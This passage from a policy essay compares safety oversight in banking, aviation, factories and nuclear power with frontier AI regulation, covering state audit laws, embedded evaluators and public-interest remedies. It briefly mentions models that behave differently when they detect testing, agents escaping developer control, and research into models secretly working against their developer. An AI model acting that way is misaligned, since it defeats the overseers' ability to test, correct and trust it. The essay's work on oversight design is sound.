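Joseph Rees titled the best-known study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Nuclear plant owners believed that another accident anywhere could close every plant. The federal Price-Anderson Act also gives them a more direct stake in each other's safety, because a serious accident at one plant can cost the owners of all other reactors more than $150 million per reactor.

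American plants have run far more reliably since then. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, and no American reactor has melted down since 1979. But it's hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The government's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), tightened its own rules after the accident, and plants earn more when they run without interruption. Every plant belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. INPO has a better reputation than planning laws, but the evidence for it is weaker than Bennear's evidence for those laws.

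INPO's oversight has also failed at times. INPO had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987, the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut. The company's board took INPO's complaints seriously only after that order, and the top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the government's power in the background. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage.

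### Four conditions

The four industries differ in whether outsiders can measure the result, whether failures show early, whether the regulator can overrule the company, and whether companies suffer from one another's failures.

| | Can outsiders measure the result? | Do failures show early? | Can the regulator overrule the company? | Do companies suffer from one another's failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
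| **Banks** | Yes, by counting defaults | Bad loans do, but a shortage of capital may show only in a crisis | Yes, supervisors approve each model | Partly: panic spreads, but governments rescue banks |
| **Boeing** | Crashes are obvious, but flaws in a design are not | Inside Boeing, yes, six years before the first crash | Yes, but the FAA lacked information and sometimes overruled its own experts | Partly: passengers may lose confidence, but a rival can gain orders |
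| **Factories** | Partly: they report their own pollution | Yes, usually within a year | Rarely over the plan, though other pollution laws apply | Hardly at all |
| **Nuclear plants** | Accidents are too rare, but shutdowns and faults are easy to count | Often, as minor faults | Yes, the NRC can close a plant | Very much |
| **Frontier AI** | Incidents can be counted, but nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe | Some do, but others may not | The EU can order a model off the market; California can't under SB 53 | Partly: a disaster might bring strict laws for all, but rivals gain from smaller setbacks |

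Four cases can't prove which condition matters most, especially since people study disasters and famous successes more than ordinary arrangements. Still, the power to overrule a company achieved less than one might expect. German supervisors could reject any bank's model, and the FAA could refuse to certify any aircraft, but both depended on the company to tell them when something was wrong. The planning laws did some good with hardly any such power, because what the public wanted from the factories was often profitable too.

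This weakens the case that SB 53 would work well if an official had to approve each framework. An official could see and reject a promise of five days' testing, but the obligations in most frameworks depend on the developer's own finding about whether a model has reached a threshold. Like a bank estimating the risk of default, the developer has an incentive to reach a lower answer, because it then needs fewer costly safeguards. OpenAI's judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy may have been honest, as may many of the banks' estimates.

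### What can't be counted

Behn and colleagues could expose the banks' bias because defaults are common. The 45 banks they studied had 66,045 lending relationships in 2008, and even a 2% default rate would produce more than 1,300 defaults to compare with the banks' estimates.

AI catastrophes will probably be too rare for this kind of check. Suppose developers release 50 models a year and say that each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe would still be 78%, compared with 98% if the developers were right.

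Nuclear regulators had the same difficulty and dealt with it partly by counting less serious events, such as emergency shutdowns. Possible equivalents for AI include how often agents escape their developer's control and how often people trick a model into giving dangerous help. Engineers know roughly how a stuck valve can lead to a meltdown, but nobody can yet say how much more dangerous a model is if it refuses 91.5% of malicious requests rather than 95%, especially when an attacker can keep trying.

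Some AI failures come to light before anyone is hurt, as when the attack on Hugging Face exposed poor monitoring at OpenAI. Passengers on the 737 MAX got less warning. But other AI failures may go unnoticed until they cause a catastrophe. Someone who uses a model to make a biological weapon, for example, has good reason to hide it until the weapon works.

### Rivals and hostages

Developers have some reason to worry about one another's accidents. The non-profit groups that sued five of them in November treated the industry as a single danger, and a catastrophe would probably lead to strict laws for everyone. But when California sued only OpenAI, OpenAI's competitors stood to gain if a court slowed it down. No equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act makes Anthropic pay for harm that an OpenAI model causes.

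The nuclear companies could also help one another more easily because most of them weren't competitors. In the 1980s, an American electricity company usually had a local monopoly, so a company in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Pennsylvania how to run a reactor safely. AI developers, however, sell similar products to the same customers. An engineer from Google DeepMind who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things very useful to Google, so Anthropic would have good reason to refuse the visit.

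AI safeguards also save developers less money than pollution plans saved factories. A developer benefits from guarding its model weights, but holding back a model for another twenty days of testing usually just reduces sales. A duty to plan is therefore less likely to pay for itself in AI than it was in factories, which could save money by letting less solvent evaporate.

Regulators in the older industries also dealt with products that changed little from year to year. A reactor runs for decades, and an airline may fly the same type of aircraft for twenty years, which gives inspectors time to learn from small faults. A frontier model may have a successor within months. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, a problem the FAA didn't have with Boeing's aircraft, even though Boeing could hide a bad test result.

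## What could make such rules more legitimate?

A legislature could keep developers' frameworks but rely on them less by writing some of the requirements itself. For example, it could require every large developer to give outside testers at least twenty business days with each new model, and to announce any weakening of its framework thirty days before the change takes effect.

Minimums like these would have stopped the hypothetical developer Flint from testing every model for ten days and calling that "appropriate". Its careful rival Cedar would then have less to gain from copying Flint's wording. Elected legislators would have set the minimum, so voters who thought it too low would know whom to blame. Advance notice would also let people object to a weaker promise while the old one still applied.

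Minimums work best for things a layperson can count or look up. A statute can easily set the number of days of testing but can't do much to ensure that the testers use them well. The public would also depend on legislators to keep the numbers up to date. Twenty days may be far too long for a minor update and too short for a new kind of model.

### The power to reject a framework

An agency could also reject frameworks that are too weak. This would add the official check that SB 53 lacks and make a public body answerable for what each framework contains.

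One possible design comes from American drug regulation. A company may start testing a new drug on people thirty days after it sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. If AI law worked this way, a slow agency couldn't stop a developer by failing to answer. But silence would count as approval, so the agency would need enough staff to read what it received. If twelve developers each revised their framework four times a year, the agency would have to read about one revision a week, which a small expert team could manage.

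A developer whose model later hurt people might argue that the state had approved its precautions. The legislature could prevent this by saying in law that approval is no defence to a lawsuit. Biased findings would be harder to prevent. German supervisors missed them in bank models they had approved. An official who approves a framework also needs someone to find out what the company does afterwards.

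### What Illinois's auditors will check

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. It must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, explain any important departures, and assess the company's internal controls.

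METR describes this as an audit of procedure. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but the law doesn't require the auditor to check whether the developer's models are safe. The auditor should notice if a company promised thirty days of outside testing and allowed only ten, but would have nothing to report if the company had promised ten, even if ten days was dangerously short.

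Checking procedure is still useful. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, it had to argue from published documents, whereas an Illinois auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published. But the audit also makes Cedar's problem worse, because the auditor is now more likely to discover Cedar's two shortened tests, while Flint's promise is so vague that the auditor can find little that violates it.

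The state will see less than the auditor does. According to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within thirty days of receiving it. It also sends officials the redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions but must describe and justify them. Even if officials ask to see the report, this part of the law entitles them only to a redacted version. The developer may also restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying, which helps prevent leaks but makes the auditor's work harder for others to check.

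An annual audit may also come late. By the time an auditor examines a model released in January, the company may have replaced it. If a promise is ambiguous, as OpenAI said its own was in February, the first outsider to interpret it will be someone the developer hired.

### California's two laws on auditors

California has taken almost the opposite approach. Governor Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026, that regulate AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

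SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, which goes further than checking a company's paperwork. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or terminating a designation, for instance over a conflict of interest, and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups also rely on developers' expertise, although engineers from different companies can at least contradict each other.

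Earlier drafts would have given these organisations far more power. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later draft, which the California Assembly analysed, would have created a state commission to write both minimum standards and stricter ones.

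Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, criticised the early draft in *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch. He compared the private certifiers to the credit-rating agencies that rated very risky loans highly before the 2008 financial crisis. He also feared that governments would stop trying to understand AI if private bodies did it for them.

The final law drops both the presumption and the commission. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the state's standards is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That answers Leicht's worry about the liability shield but only partly answers his worry about the state's expertise. Officials won't test models themselves, but they will still have to learn enough to judge the applicants. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, described the result as a "voluntary flexible framework"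 in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law on AI. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors to evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Someone who helped run a system at a developer can't audit that system for twelve months afterwards. An earlier draft also banned auditors from joining the company for twelve months after an audit, but legislators removed this. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of the law's.

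AB 1405 also requires auditors to list what they could not examine, so a company can't present a narrow audit as complete without contradicting its own auditor. But the auditor gives its report to the company, and the law doesn't require either to publish it. The penalty for misconduct is removal from the register and possible referral to the attorney general.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". Its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that AI auditing had no objective standards and that a register without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. She had a point, because the law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only where suitable ones exist. But auditors will struggle to develop good standards if nobody has to hire them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going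 to be the year of the AI audit", sees the two laws as groundwork for later requirements.

### Who should pay the auditor?

The Illinois law and both California laws let the audited company pay for the audit. In Illinois, and for the verification organisations under SB 813, the payment cannot depend on the result. This bars a developer from paying more for a favourable report, but an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor expects $8 million in fees from a developer over the next four years, and a harsh report would raise its chance of losing the client from 10% to 50%. The harsh report would cost the auditor $3.2 million on average, even if nobody at the developer mentions money. A lost client would also be hard to replace, because frontier AI has only a dozen or so possible clients.

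An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked could help a lot. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers and the state regulator then assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and remeasured the pollution at some plants to check their figures. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

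The Gujarat researchers changed several things at once, so their result doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. A second team can't remeasure an AI model's danger the way it can remeasure smoke, but it can check whether testers had thirty days. The Gujarat method therefore suits procedural audits like those in Illinois fairly well.

Illinois already requires large AI developers to share the cost of running its law. The legislature could raise that fee and have the state choose and pay the auditors. The public would then depend on officials to choose well, and a governor who disliked a company could send it a hostile auditor. Choosing auditors at random from a list of qualified firms would reduce that risk if the list were long enough, but at the moment it would be very short.

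### Public experts

A government could also employ the experts itself. Britain's AI Security Institute, the largest public body devoted to testing frontier models, had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them do legal and policy work rather than test models.

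The three bodies have very different rights. The British institute tests unreleased models because developers agree to let it, and no British law requires them to. The American centre also relies on agreements with companies. A developer that dislikes the institute's findings can offer less access next time, so the institute has a reason to keep developers happy even though they don't pay it.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission examine a general-purpose model without the developer's consent. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough, and ask for the source code. A company that refuses can face the same fines as for other breaches of the Act. The Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can formally warn the AI Office about a dangerous model and help evaluate it. But the Act mainly covers models that companies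 put on the European market, so it is doubtful how far the AI Office could insist on testing a model that a Californian company was still using only internally.

According to METR, the EU's voluntary Code also calls for signatories to bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and at least every six months for their most capable models. The evaluators may need access to the model's reasoning and to a version with few safeguards, because refusals can mask the model's knowledge.

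Public experts would make most of the other remedies more reliable, because officials can't reject a bad framework or spot a lazy audit without understanding the subject. These experts would be independent of the companies but not of politicians. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes as their priorities changed. Hiring is also difficult because developers can offer engineers several times a government salary. A legislature could protect a public expert body with a secure budget and a legal right to publish, and could require developers to give it access to models before release.

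### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. With that access, evaluators could follow how a company trains a model and ask its engineers about odd results, which they can't do if they are given only the finished model.

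The first difficulty was publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published, because they feared losing trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* also describes a contract under which evaluators needed the company's consent to publish confidential information. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

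Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on October 15, is much better than those early demands. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require certain narrow kinds of redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

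The terms for Anthropic's other evaluators are weaker. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, was the first evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic pays Faculty directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

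Accountants learned about this danger from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Congress then banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. Accenture's partnership doesn't show that Faculty will be lenient with Anthropic, but a similar rule would keep that question from arising.

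OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on November 16. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise, because evaluators get only the access each project needs. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

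That arrangement depends heavily on employees' willingness to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, an evaluator will learn less if staff think they could be fired for speaking candidly. A law could help by protecting employees who speak to approved evaluators. Illinois protects safety staff who report serious dangers to state or federal officials or to certain colleagues, but its protections don't cover reports to outside evaluators.

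According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. Even so, a 2009 review led by David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its supervisors too deferential to the banks they watched. Evaluators who share an office with engineers and need the company's invitation to stay will probably find deference even harder to avoid.

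The companies have also discussed barring embedded evaluators from working at two of them at once. This would protect trade secrets, but an evaluator that knows two companies can tell when one is less careful than the other. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Non-profits that refuse developers' money need donors instead, who may have strong views of their own about AI.

### Giving public-interest groups the regulator's powers

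In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same right to take the company to court. They called this tripartism. A company that wanted to capture the regulator would then have to win over the group too, and the group could expose a bad deal or sue to undo it.

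If the Midas Project had held this position in February, it could have read the tests behind OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It could also have asked a judge to decide what the framework meant if the attorney general had done nothing.

Illinois's law gives outsiders much less. Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident, but officials don't have to review the report, and only the attorney general can sue under the law for a penalty.

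Choosing the group is an obvious difficulty. A few activists may represent the public no better than a few engineers do. The non-profits that sued five developers in November want the companies to stop developing more advanced models, and many people may not want them to stop. A company could also secretly fund a friendly group. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the position contestable, so that a rival could try to replace a group that had become too cosy or too extreme. That helps if several competent groups exist. Groups would also need secure facilities and vetted staff before they could see the details of a biological-weapons test.

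American environmental law has a more limited version of the right to sue. Under the Clean Water Act, someone affected by illegal pollution can sue the polluter after giving sixty days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case diligently. Any penalty goes to the Treasury. California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals, lets private enforcers keep a quarter of the penalty, and businesses complain that some lawyers bring Proposition 65 cases mainly for the settlement money. A legislature that opened SB 53 to private lawsuits would therefore do better to copy the Clean Water Act.

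### Asking ordinary people about acceptable risk

Public-interest groups represent people who already care about an issue. Organisers of a citizens' assembly instead select ordinary people by lottery, so that the members roughly resemble the population. The members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence over several days, and make recommendations. Such assemblies are suited to advising on how much danger a release may impose on strangers, which is the question developers have least right to answer.

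Assemblies on AI have so far dealt with broader or milder questions than what chance of a catastrophe to tolerate. In 2024 the Belgian government had 60 randomly selected people discuss AI over three weekends, and they produced general aims for European policy. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States online. Most accepted that a chatbot could use a person's earlier conversations to improve its answers, as long as it told the person. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. These principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own, and a model trained on them showed less social bias in tests.

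The projects show that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly and that their answers can differ from a developer's. But Meta and Anthropic helped choose the questions in their own projects, and a company is unlikely to ask the public whether it should release its next model at all. A legislature or an independent body would have to set the agenda and choose the experts for an assembly on catastrophic risk. It would also have to help members understand very small probabilities. People easily grasp the difference between ten deaths and a hundred, but a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster can feel much like a 1-in-10,000 chance.

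Chance can distort the result too. If 45% of the population supports a limit, a random group of 100 people will still have a majority for it about 13% of the time, before any discussion. And the people not selected have not authorised anything. Ireland dealt with this lack of authorisation by holding a referendum. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitution's provisions on abortion, but the change happened only after 66% of voters approved it the next year. An assembly on AI could similarly recommend a tolerable level of risk to the legislature, which would have to vote on it and explain any departure from the recommendation.

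The table sets these remedies against four things that a legitimate regulator needs.

| Remedy | Public authorisation | Competence | Independence from developers | Openness to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimums in the statute** | Strong: legislators choose them | Good for simple duties, poor for testing methods | Good, apart from lobbying | Voters can seek a change |
| **Power to reject frameworks** | Good, if the legislature sets the standard | Depends on expert staff | Fair: officials rely on company data | Good, if reasons are public and courts can review them |
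| **Illinois's audits** | Good: the law requires them | Good for procedure; safety isn't covered | Weak: the developer chooses and pays | Fair: the public sees a redacted report |
| **SB 813 and AB 1405** | Partial: the state vets auditors but requires no audits | Uncertain while standards are missing | Fair: conflict rules, but the company pays | Weak: audit reports can stay private |
| **Auditors assigned by the state** | Good | Limited by the number of qualified firms | Strong | Good, if someone rechecks the work |
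| **Public institutes** | Good | Potentially the strongest | Strong with a legal right of access, weaker without one | Depends on a right to publish |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Weak: the companies invite them | Strong | Weak to fair: the company sets the terms | Fair at Anthropic for METR, weaker for others |
| **Tripartism** | Partial: nobody elects the groups | Varies by group | Strong, if funding is public knowledge | Very strong: the groups can sue |
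| **Citizens' assemblies** | Good only once a legislature or referendum adopts the result | Good on acceptable risk, poor on technical facts | Strong, unless a company sets the agenda | Good, if the evidence and reasons are public |
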